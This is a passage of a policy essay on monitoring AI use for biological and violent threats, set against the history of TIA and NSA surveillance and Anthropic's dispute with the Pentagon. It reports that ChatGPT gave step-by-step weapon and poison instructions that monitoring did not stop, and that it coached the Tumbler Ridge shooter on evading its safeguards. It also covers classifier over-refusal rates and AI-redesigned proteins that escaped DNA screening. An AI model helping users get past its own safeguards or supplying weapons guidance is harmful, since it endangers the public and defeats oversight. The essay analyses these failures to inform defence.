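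A virologist might ask how a virus spreads and have the classifier block the answer. A reviewer who sees years of ordinary laboratory work in her account has little reason to investigate further. If she needs such answers regularly, she may be able to apply for an exemption. Anthropic lets some users work with models that these classifiers do not restrict. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how OpenAI offers selected biodefense developers a specialized biology model, GPT-Rosalind.

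The companies have described the last step, referring users to the police, only in general terms. American law does not require them to report a user who asks how to make a biological weapon. The law on email and similar services allows a provider to give a customer's messages to the government if it judges that an emergency threatens death or serious injury.

### What the companies have counted

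Anthropic's first real-time classifiers, described in early 2025, raised the share of ordinary exchanges that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, the company reported that an improved version refused 0.05 percent of live traffic. Since nearly all users are harmless, most of those refusals were probably false alarms. At that rate, 100 million exchanges would produce 50,000 refusals.

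Nobody can measure in the same way how many dangerous requests get through. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that the company needed "near perfection" (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). Futurism quoted him as saying that 99 percent, or even "one in 100,000 performance", was not sufficient. As a rough illustration of why, suppose 500 people a year seek help with a weapon and each sends 100 requests. A filter that missed 1 percent would let 500 of the 50,000 requests through. A filter that missed one in 100,000 would still have a 39 percent chance of letting at least one through.

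Other published figures are sparse:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless exchanges wrongly blocked | At most 0.05% of traffic, as of January 2026 | No rate published for live traffic |
| Accounts closed over biology | No total; only those in five case studies | Hundreds, according to the Wall Street Journal |
| Referrals to authorities | Findings from at least one case | None of those hundreds |
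| Share of flagged accounts that were dangerous | Not published | Not published |
| Confirmed weapons plots | None published | None published |

The Journal's figure of hundreds covers people who had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step instructions that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. In those cases, monitoring let OpenAI find the user but did not stop ChatGPT from answering. Some of the users may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the model, and without a count of serious cases, it is unclear how many, if any, were planning an attack.

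### Five scientists' projects

Anthropic's September report gives the most detailed public account of what monitoring for biological misuse has found. It describes five research projects. Anthropic withheld the names, institutions and countries involved because it did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes the immune system. The classifier had stopped every related exchange, but staff investigated because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The company banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities, but the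 platform's operator was back within days.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models confined this work to Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company estimated that Claude gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. For a third project, on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole grant application in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the proposal aimed to weaken the virus.

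The last two projects, on venoms and toxins, went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep amateurs from making known weapons. The users were experts designing new molecules that might become painkillers or poisons. The company banned their accounts because they were in unsupported regions, so it did not have to judge their biology.

In most of these cases, who was asking mattered more than what they asked. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because it started from known institutions, this was closer to subject-based search, which TIA's successors and the NSA's analysts also found more workable. A search of this kind cannot find an unaffiliated amateur, the person the companies had in mind when they set their thresholds in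 2025.

Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before its release, drew a stronger conclusion than Anthropic did, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI (Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the same reporter, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Klein's description fits the evidence better. Biologists study how viruses spread in order to design vaccines, and a military institute may do defensive work. The Soviet weapons program employed thousands of scientists who believed their research was defensive, as Anthropic noted, so even a user's honest answer may not show whether the research is meant for weapons.

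Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot both permit beneficial research and prevent harm when the two involve the same questions. It wants companies to offer their strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked, and to keep enough data to notice misuse. OpenAI proposed a similar approach in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, under which trusted institutions would get advanced tools for defense. Confirming where someone works provides an independent check that a conversation does not. But the company also learns more about every applicant, and a capable scientist at an obscure university may have trouble qualifying.

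On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). The concern extends beyond biology, since Amodei's essay also discusses cyberattacks. But Anthropic earns money from releasing models and so has every reason to present its filters as adequate, which makes its decision to wait better evidence of their limits than any of the published rates.

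### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The best-documented case of an AI company deciding whether to call the police involved guns. In June 2025 OpenAI's misuse detection flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager who had been describing violent scenarios, and staff reviewed and banned the account. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the case and some wanted to alert Canadian police, but the company decided against it. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, injured about 25 and then committed suicide, according to police statements in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

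Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. She wrote that in June 2025 the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning", its standard for a referral, as quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the name. The ban therefore had not kept the user off the service or alerted anyone outside the company to the danger.

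A referral might not have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the home over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there that they later returned. A report from OpenAI could have made them take the case more seriously, but it would have reached them alongside reports about other people who write about violence and never commit any. The NSA's telephone tips gave the FBI about 82 useless leads for each useful one, which shows how much a generous standard for referral can add to investigators' workload.

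O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for reporting accounts more flexible, so that a user need not name a target, a method and a time, and that it would have reported the account under the new rules. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

eWeek's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reported that Canada's leaders called for new protocols on how AI companies handle threats. By July, British Columbia was planning legal action against OpenAI for failing to notify the police (Strickland, *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). In September, the province's attorney general asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code so that someone would be accountable for what AI systems do (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code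 change*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company challenged the order in October (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

By then the dispute had widened beyond OpenAI's silence to include ChatGPT's answers to the shooter. The journalist Mark Follman had obtained some of the shooter's conversations, which he described in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026). According to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, they showed that the chatbot had coached the shooter on getting around its safeguards. Better referral rules would not have changed what the model told the user, so the case is evidence of two separate failures.

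An imminence test works even less well for biological threats than for shootings, because someone with a gun can attack within hours, while a person trying to grow a pathogen may need months of work that looks like study. By the time an attack was imminent, that person might have stopped asking questions. OpenAI reported none of the hundreds of ChatGPT users in the Journal's investigation to the authorities. In *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), CybersecAsia asked whether the company should have reported them. Reporting them all would have given police hundreds of names with little to show who was planning a poisoning and who was writing a novel. A more workable rule might be to report users who combine questions like theirs with a sign of action, such as naming a target or trying to buy materials.

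### Models that no company can watch

All of this monitoring requires the company to run the model itself. Anyone with suitable hardware can privately run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. The developer cannot read those conversations or close an account, and users can remove any filter that comes with the model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If the gap stays that short, a dangerous capability can be confined to monitored models only briefly before an open-weight model offers something similar.

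Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, shortens the delay. Anthropic reported that it had disrupted unauthorized distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February 2026. Several of the companies it named, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish the weights of many of their models. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little biology, because it acquires general reasoning skill. Distillation does not copy the classifiers that guard Claude. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and favors restrictions on them, but the technical point does not depend on its motives.

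Developers can reduce the danger before they publish a model. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, to estimate what a hostile user could achieve. It concluded that even this version fell short of the High threshold. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) describes a model trained without texts on sensitive biology. The model resisted extensive attempts to add the missing knowledge through further training, though it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Such precautions must work at release, because developers cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

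### Screening orders for DNA

People who want to build a virus or toxin gene usually need synthetic DNA, whichever AI model they use, and most laboratories order it from specialist companies. Many of these companies check the sequence and the customer. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which adopted a common screening protocol in 2009, estimate that they account for about 80 percent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

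Screening software divides a customer's DNA order into short stretches and compares each one and the protein it would encode with databases of known genes. US guidance from 2010 recommended checking stretches of 200 DNA letters, and a 2023 revision planned to shorten them to 50. Shorter stretches catch smaller fragments but match harmless genes more often. The software flags the order if the closest match belongs to a controlled pathogen or toxin. Because dangerous microbes share many routine genes with harmless ones, a specialist then checks what the flagged gene does.

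The company also confirms who the customer is, whether the institution exists and whether the order fits the institution's work. If doubts remain, the company should refuse the order, and the American guidance advises it to contact the FBI. Screening orders is more manageable than reading chatbot conversations because there are far fewer orders than messages, every buyer has to give a delivery address, and a shipment can wait a day while someone makes a phone call.

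The comparison works only if a dangerous gene resembles one in the database. Proteins with quite different sequences can have the same shape and function, and AI design tools have made it easier to find them. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and several screening organizations used openly available software to generate more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern. They ran these versions through four screening tools, which missed many of them.

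The researchers alerted the tools' makers before publishing and worked with them on improvements. The improved tools detected, on average, about 97 percent of the versions that the computer models rated most likely to keep their function. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the undetected ones would have worked. They withheld the most sensitive data and asked an independent biosecurity organization to decide who may see it.

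The rules lag behind the software. In 2024 the White House required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The administration's AI plan that July again called for requiring federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen. These requirements apply only to buyers that take federal money. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require the suppliers themselves to screen.

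In October 2024, Britain published voluntary guidance with similar screening steps for suppliers and their customers. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require sellers of sensitive biotechnology products to check their customers and report suspicious orders. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it can take effect.

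## Votes, contracts and polls on the appetite for monitoring

AI companies now search their users' conversations for dangerous patterns, and DNA suppliers check their customers' orders, so the cancellations of 2003 did not turn Americans against monitoring in general. The cancellations may still have had narrower effects on legislators, agencies, companies or the public, and the evidence differs for each group.

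### Legislators

Congress never objected to data mining itself. In November 2002, the month of Safire's column, it passed the Homeland Security Act, which required the new Department of Homeland Security to use data mining to detect terrorist threats (Cate 2008, *Government Data Mining*). Congress left that requirement in place when it banned TIA ten months later.

In February 2003, at the height of the dispute, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld appointed the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee, which made the most ambitious attempt to write rules for such searches. Newton Minow, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, led it, and Fred Cate, a law professor, was its counsel. In its 2004 report, *Safeguarding Privacy in the Fight Against Terrorism*, the committee called TIA "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends". It considered data mining vital against terrorism,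 but warned that searching the records of people who had done nothing suspicious could become a modern form of the "general searches" that the Bill of Rights was written to prevent.

The Pentagon's Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee proposed that the head of an agency first certify in writing that no less intrusive method would be as effective, and that the agency had a system for dealing with people it wrongly flagged. Analysts would work on records without names wherever practicable. To search records that identified Americans, or to put the names back, the Pentagon would need an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court could approve either a single search or a whole program (Onley 2004, *Pentagon Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee urges data mining framework*). In an emergency, the Pentagon could search first and apply to the court within 48 hours.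 Searches that began with a particular suspect would be exempt.

To get an order, the Pentagon would have had to show that the search was likely to produce information about terrorists or weapons of mass destruction. A pattern-based search in which one alarm in a thousand was correct might have failed that test. But the committee let each agency decide how many false alarms were acceptable, and a judge might have deferred to the agency's figure.

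The Pentagon's deputy secretary approved the recommendations that applied to the department in August 2006, more than two years after the committee delivered them. Minow nevertheless told NPR's *Safeguarding Privacy While Mining Data* that the government had largely ignored the report. Both accounts can be true, because the Pentagon could adopt internal rules but could not give a court new duties. Only Congress could do that, and it held a hearing on some of the proposals but did not enact them. A bipartisan committee convened by The Constitution Project (2009), a legal research group, found that data mining still "has substantially avoided direct regulation".

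Court approval by itself would have been a weak safeguard. In May 2006, three months before the Pentagon accepted the committee's proposals, the same court secretly approved the NSA's collection of nearly all Americans' phone records. The law it acted under did not require it to consider whether anonymous data would be enough, and the program produced very little.

Congress did pass a law requiring agencies to report on their data mining. Russ Feingold, a Democrat from Wisconsin, introduced the bill on 10 January 2007 with a Republican, John Sununu, and two other Democrats. Feingold (2007), in *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, also thanked Wyden for his support. That month Harris (2007), who led the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged senators to go further and bar agencies from using pattern-based searches against terrorism until they had shown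 that the searches worked. The law instead lets agencies mine data as long as they tell Congress about it, as Mark (2007) explained in *Data-Mine Time in The Senate*. They must describe the technology, assess its effectiveness and its effect on privacy, and update the report at least once a year. They can put sensitive details in an annex that only certain committees see.

This law is the clearest legislative result of the TIA fight, since some of the same senators were behind it and it covers the kind of search that had alarmed them. Its effect has been small. Agencies need not report searches that start from a known person, so ODNI's 2009 report left out many of its link-analysis tools, according to Nextgov's *Advocacy group urges a broader view of data mining* (2010). ODNI later covered the three years from 2021 to 2023 in a single report. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC,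 2025) retold the story of TIA in a November 2025 paper asking Congress to strengthen the law, and wrote that the executive branch "has not lost its fascination with data mining". Privacy advocates still cite TIA, although EPIC's summary that Congress "swiftly struck it down" omits the work that section 8131 let continue.

The reporting requirement became law on 3 August 2007. Two days later President Bush signed the Protect America Act, which let the NSA monitor people it reasonably believed to be abroad without individual court orders, even when they were talking to Americans. House votes since then show when legislators became more cautious:

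| Date | What the House voted on | Yes–No |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | The Protect America Act | 227–183 |
| July 2013 | Ending bulk collection of phone records | 205–217, failed |
| May 2015 | The USA FREEDOM Act, which ended it | 338–88 |
| January 2018 | Renewing section 702 | 256–164 |
| April 2024 | Requiring a warrant to search section 702 data for Americans | 212–212, failed |
| April 2024 | Barring agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get | 219–199, no Senate vote |

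The TIA dispute does not appear to have created a lasting majority against surveillance. In 2007, when memories of it were fresh and the administration's warrantless wiretapping was already public, the House expanded the NSA's powers. The House shifted in July 2013, seven weeks after Edward Snowden's first disclosures, when seven members changing sides would have ended the phone records program. Since then it has often divided almost evenly on proposals to protect Americans' data, but it has kept renewing the underlying powers.

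### Agencies

Many agencies kept mining data after the ban on TIA. Eight months later, in May 2004, Congress's auditors published a survey. According to Cate's summary, it found 122 pattern-based projects, under way or planned, that used personal information. Thirty-six drew on data from private companies. Most of the projects had ordinary purposes such as detecting fraud, and only 14 of all those surveyed concerned intelligence and terrorism.

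The FBI built something closer to what TIA's critics had feared. By 2006 its Investigative Data Warehouse held more than 659 million records from 50 sources inside and outside the bureau, and about 13,000 agents and analysts ran a million queries a month. The warehouse let them search many databases at once, which had also been the aim of Genisys, one of DARPA's TIA projects. The FBI demonstrated the warehouse to reporters and kept using it.

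Some agencies changed how they presented their work. TIA's contractors renamed the surviving prototype, and Congress moved the money into a secret budget. This is good evidence that people close to the program thought its name was a liability. It is weaker evidence that TIA changed how agencies in general presented their work, because the NSA had classified its collection of phone records from the start, before anyone outside the Pentagon had heard of TIA.

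Letting officials bet money would have raised legal and ethical problems even without the 2003 scandal, so the classified prediction market's use of points instead of money may not have been a response to it. The agencies did wait seven years after PAM to open a market, and they opened it in secret, but fear of another scandal was not a main reason it failed.

The scandal might also have made individual officials more cautious. Cate thought they might avoid programs that could cost them their jobs, as TIA had cost Poindexter his. The next large controversy began in December 2005, when the press exposed the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. But Michael Hayden, who had run it, became director of the CIA five months later.

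### Buying commercial data

TIA's designers wanted to test whether the government would benefit from transaction records it did not already hold. Agencies now buy such records, a practice that rests on two Supreme Court decisions. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) the court held that people have no constitutional expectation of privacy in the records their bank keeps about them, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) it held the same about the numbers they dial. Cate argued that these rulings made little sense once companies recorded almost everything people did. In 2018 the court made an exception, ruling that the government needs a warrant to demand a long history of a phone's locations from the phone company.

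Some agencies concluded that the exception did not apply to data they bought. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it had purchased phone location data covering Americans without a warrant. The NSA later acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet use. ODNI has treated the matter as a privacy problem, listing commercially available information among the major initiatives in its account of its civil liberties work in 2024. But the House bill to restrict purchases died in the Senate.

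These purchases are the best evidence that the ban on TIA did not establish a general principle. Congress stopped one research program from searching Americans' commercial records, but other agencies were later able to buy such records. Public evidence shows what some of them bought, but not how often they search the data for suspicious patterns, as TIA would have done, rather than look up a known suspect.

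### Companies before 2026

In the years after TIA, companies faced boycott threats, lawsuits and investigations over sharing data with the government. Delta Air Lines withdrew from a test of CAPPS II, a passenger-screening system, after the threat of a boycott. JetBlue, Northwest and American faced class-action lawsuits for sharing passenger records. European regulators investigated SWIFT, a cooperative that carries messages about international bank transfers, because it had complied with 65 US Treasury subpoenas by the end of 2006. AT&T and Verizon faced more than three dozen lawsuits over their alleged help to the NSA.

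Cate expected this backlash to make industry hesitant to share data. It may have done so for a while, but Congress removed much of the phone companies' risk in 2008 by giving them immunity from the lawsuits. The companies' customers were also reacting to the exposure of their own records, and nothing suggests that their anger depended on TIA.

Snowden's disclosures had a more visible effect. Google and Yahoo, for instance, encrypted the traffic between their data centers after learning that the NSA had been tapping it. They still had to obey court orders, so the encryption mainly stopped collection they had not known about.

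### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic lost much of its government business because it refused to allow its AI model, Claude, to be used for mass surveillance of Americans. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

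These terms were only a contractual promise, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the system could not block an answer. Anthropic therefore could not see what its military customers were doing, although it searches ordinary users' conversations for signs of weapons work.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that AI changed what was possible in monitoring Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

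At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he warned, the Pentagon would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions or declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or compromise military systems. The department's spokesman had denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal.

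The two positions differed in practice because of purchased data, which meant that "all lawful uses" did not clearly exclude mass surveillance. In his public refusal on 26 February, Amodei said that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon had conceded something very similar in 2003, when it wrote that TIA's tools could eliminate the "practical obscurity" of scattered records. Neither side mentioned TIA in the exchanges that the court summarized.

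President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline passed. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal, so the litigation split between two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. She did not decide whether the surveillance at issue would be lawful, and she accepted that the Pentagon could choose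 another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not written for suppliers that are open about their limits and enforce them honestly. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 20 November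 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018. This designation remains in force for now, although the other has been ruled unlawful.

Other companies were more willing. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon just as Anthropic's talks collapsed, though it soon announced added terms barring deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. In May the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies. In January Hegseth had instructed officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so the contracts' limits on surveillance depend largely on what the law forbids.

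The dispute shows that at least one company would accept heavy losses over domestic surveillance, and that the government could find other suppliers. Anthropic had reasons beyond principle to hold its position, because a reputation for safety helps it recruit staff and win customers. Even so, it had agreed to support most of the intelligence work the Pentagon asked for. If the Washington ruling survives, a company that writes a similar limit into its contract will risk being excluded from defense work. That risk will probably discourage other companies more than anything that happened in 2003.

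### What the press made of PAM

Robin Hanson, who helped design PAM, later tested whether journalists who knew more about it liked it better. *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*, his working paper summarized by Econlib (2005), used independent raters to score how favorable an impression each of 396 articles gave of the market. Hanson compared the scores with six signs that an article was well informed: whether it mentioned someone with firsthand knowledge, how long after the scandal it appeared, its length, whether it was news or opinion, the publication's prestige, and how often the publication came out. Better-informed articles were more favorable, and early reports in daily papers were the most scornful.

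The pattern in the coverage is plausible, and using outside raters was a sensible precaution because the author was studying criticism of his own project. The interpretation is less secure. Nearly everyone with firsthand knowledge of PAM had worked on it, so articles that mentioned such people would tend to include a defense. Hanson's own *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market* lists television interviews he gave from the day of the cancellation. A later publication date is also an ambiguous sign. Once the Pentagon had cancelled the market, its opponents had little reason to keep writing about it, while economists who thought it had been misjudged did. Longer articles have more room for both sides, whether or not the writer knows more.

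None of this could have saved PAM, which ended one day after the senators' press conference. But the study suggests that journalists who returned to the subject soon lost their disgust. That fits the later growth of commercial exchanges, which attracted millions of dollars in bets on wars before Congress began to act against them.

### The public

Pollsters asked about surveillance in general far more often than about TIA. The Pew Research Center repeatedly asked whether the average person would need to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. The September 11 attacks raised the share who said yes from 29 percent in 1997 to 55 percent just afterward. It had fallen to 49 percent by June 2002, five months before most Americans could have heard of TIA, then to 44 percent in August 2003 and 38 percent in July 2004. The share was already falling before the TIA controversy and kept falling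 at about the same pace afterward, so the controversy made no visible difference.

Polls about the NSA's collection of phone records depended heavily on the question. Each of these sampled between about 500 and 1,000 adults:

| Poll | Question | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post–ABC News, May 2006 | Is it an acceptable way to investigate terrorism? | 63% | 35% |
| USA Today–Gallup, May 2006 | Do you approve of the program? | 43% | 51% |
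| Pew–Washington Post, June 2013 | Is it an acceptable way to investigate terrorism? | 56% | 41% |
| Gallup, June 2013 | Do you approve of the program? | 37% | 53% |

Support differed by about 20 points between the two questions in each year, but fell by only 6 or 7 points on each question over the seven years between the polls. The 2006 question that drew the most support also told people that the NSA was not listening to their conversations. A single poll therefore cannot establish whether the public accepts or rejects monitoring.

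Party loyalty mattered as well. In January 2006, under a Republican president, 75 percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats thought the NSA's warrantless wiretapping acceptable. In June 2013, under a Democrat, 52 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats accepted the phone records program. The programs were not identical, but many people seem to have judged them by who was in charge.

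Snowden's disclosures did change public opinion. Pew asked the same question about the government's collection of phone and internet data in July 2013 and January 2014, and approval fell from 50 percent to 40 percent.

Americans are now fairly open to AI in crime detection. In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 adults what part AI should play in various tasks. Seventy percent thought it should have at least a small role in searching for financial crimes, and 61 percent in identifying suspects. But "a small role" is easy to accept, and Pew asked about crimes in general without mentioning any loss of privacy. People might be more willing to let a company read their conversations to stop a biological attack, or much less willing once they learned how many innocent users' conversations its staff would review.

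### Separating the causes

TIA's own effect is easiest to look for between November 2002, when the public heard of the program, and December 2005, when the exposure of the NSA's wiretapping started a new controversy. In that period Congress banned TIA, the government dropped CAPPS II, the airline passenger screening program, and most of the states that had joined or considered joining MATRIX, the police database, left or decided against joining. All were public programs that would have searched Americans' records, and their critics often compared them with TIA. But each also had its own problems. Passengers were angry at the airlines, and the federal money for MATRIX ran out.

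Over the same period, the FBI's data warehouse and the NSA's secret collection both grew. Cheap storage and the fear of another attack are enough to explain this growth without the cancellations. The Snowden disclosures can explain the sudden shifts in votes and polls during 2013, but storage costs cannot, since they had been falling for decades. Better AI is the most likely reason Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about purchased data in 2026, because the data had been on sale for years and software had only recently become able to read so much of it.

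## What the history can and cannot show about monitoring for AI-enabled catastrophe

Writers have drawn opposite lessons from the cancellation of TIA. Some think Congress should have kept the research in public view, and others think it should have banned much more. Their disagreement matters more now that one person with AI's help might be able to kill millions.

### Keeping the research in the open

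Within months of the ban, Taipale (2003) predicted in *Data Mining and Domestic Security* that it would be a "pyrrhic victory" for civil liberties. He reasoned that software for analyzing personal records would exist whatever Congress did, because businesses and scientists wanted it too. If Congress closed a public program, he thought, agencies would do similar work where outsiders could not inspect it, and without the privacy tools that the program had been developing.

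Events supported much of this. A new sponsor took over the TIA prototype, and DARPA's privacy research lost its funding. David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, whose efforts had helped end TIA, called the closure a "very important action" but conceded that some of the work had "gone underground". Nobody outside the government can measure how much of it did. Harper (2007), in *Written Questions for Jim Harper*, told senators that secrecy made it hard even to determine which programs used data mining.

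Taipale quoted an article reporting that President Bush, when he signed the law, declined to treat its classified annex as part of the act, so the restriction did not cover anything in the annex. That was an overstatement, because Congress put the limits on deploying the surviving tools in the published text of section 8131, where they applied regardless of the annex's status.

The dates are a bigger problem for his argument. Schneier and Cohn (2026) note in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* that the government decided to collect Americans' telephone records immediately after the September 11 attacks, two years before Congress banned TIA, so the ban cannot have pushed that program into secrecy. TIA ran openly beside it for more than a year without making the NSA's collection any more open. If Congress had let TIA continue, the country might have had both programs.

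Taipale could reply that he was defending research into safeguards, which the NSA might later have adopted. The journalist Shane Harris wrote in *Mea Culpa* (Wittes, 2011) that he had once expected intelligence leaders to welcome software that shielded innocent people and exposed abuse. He then discovered that the government had abandoned this research when it handed TIA to the NSA. He concluded that officials who have the chance to build in such protections decline, citing cost, delay and impracticality. If he is right, the ban ended valuable research, but a few more years of public research would not have put the safeguards into use. Congress would have had to require agencies to adopt them.

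An earlier episode described by Taipale also suggests that opponents need a general law. In 1965 the Bureau of the Budget proposed a single National Data Center for federal records, but it had backed off by 1968 after a critical magazine article and congressional hearings. Taipale argues that this victory had a hidden drawback. Records scattered among many offices protected people by accident, so the country saw no need for a strong privacy law. Networks later joined the records together. He overstates this when he writes that the political need for such a law never arose, since Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974. But that act mainly governs federal agencies' own files and leaves most commercial records alone, a gap that agencies now use when they buy data.

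In his 2007 testimony Taipale added that rigid prohibitions might not survive another catastrophe. He instead proposed conditions for using the technology: agencies should treat a match only as a reason to investigate further, and should search for patterns only where there is political consensus that prevention is necessary, as with terrorism. Biological attacks would easily meet the last condition. For AI companies, the equivalent would be to publish how their monitoring works and its error rates before a disaster creates pressure to expand that monitoring hastily.

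### Limits that cover every agency and purchased data

Civil-liberties groups tell the story differently. According to Privacy SOS, a campaigning website, Congress bowed to public outcry and then secretly funded the research's move to the NSA. The lesson of this account seems to be that the classified exception defeated the ban, so future limits should have no exceptions.

The exception explains only part of what happened. Section 8131 already covered every federal agency, but it banned only Total Information Awareness and programs descended from it. An agency broke no law by writing new software for the same kind of search or by buying commercial records. The FBI's data warehouse needed no classified exception. The advocates' conclusion still stands, but for a different reason. A lasting limit has to apply to an activity, such as searching Americans' records without suspicion, regardless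 of who does it or what the software is called.

Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* compares the NSA's phone program, which collected one type of record, with agencies' current purchases of dozens of types, including locations, browsing histories and financial transactions. One military command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Older software linked files through shared details such as a telephone number. Language models can also read unstructured text, match anonymous accounts to named people and infer political views. An analyst could ask a model which people in a dataset were likely to join a protest.

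The rules leave much to agencies' discretion. In June 2026 the Supreme Court extended its warrant requirement to short location histories that the government compels companies to hand over, but agencies maintain that the requirement does not cover data they buy. A 2024 policy for the intelligence agencies lets each agency decide what counts as a "substantial" volume of Americans' information. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) concluded that few laws limit what the government can do with AI. *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026) urged Congress to restrict purchased data and Americans' messages collected under section 702 before renewing that law.

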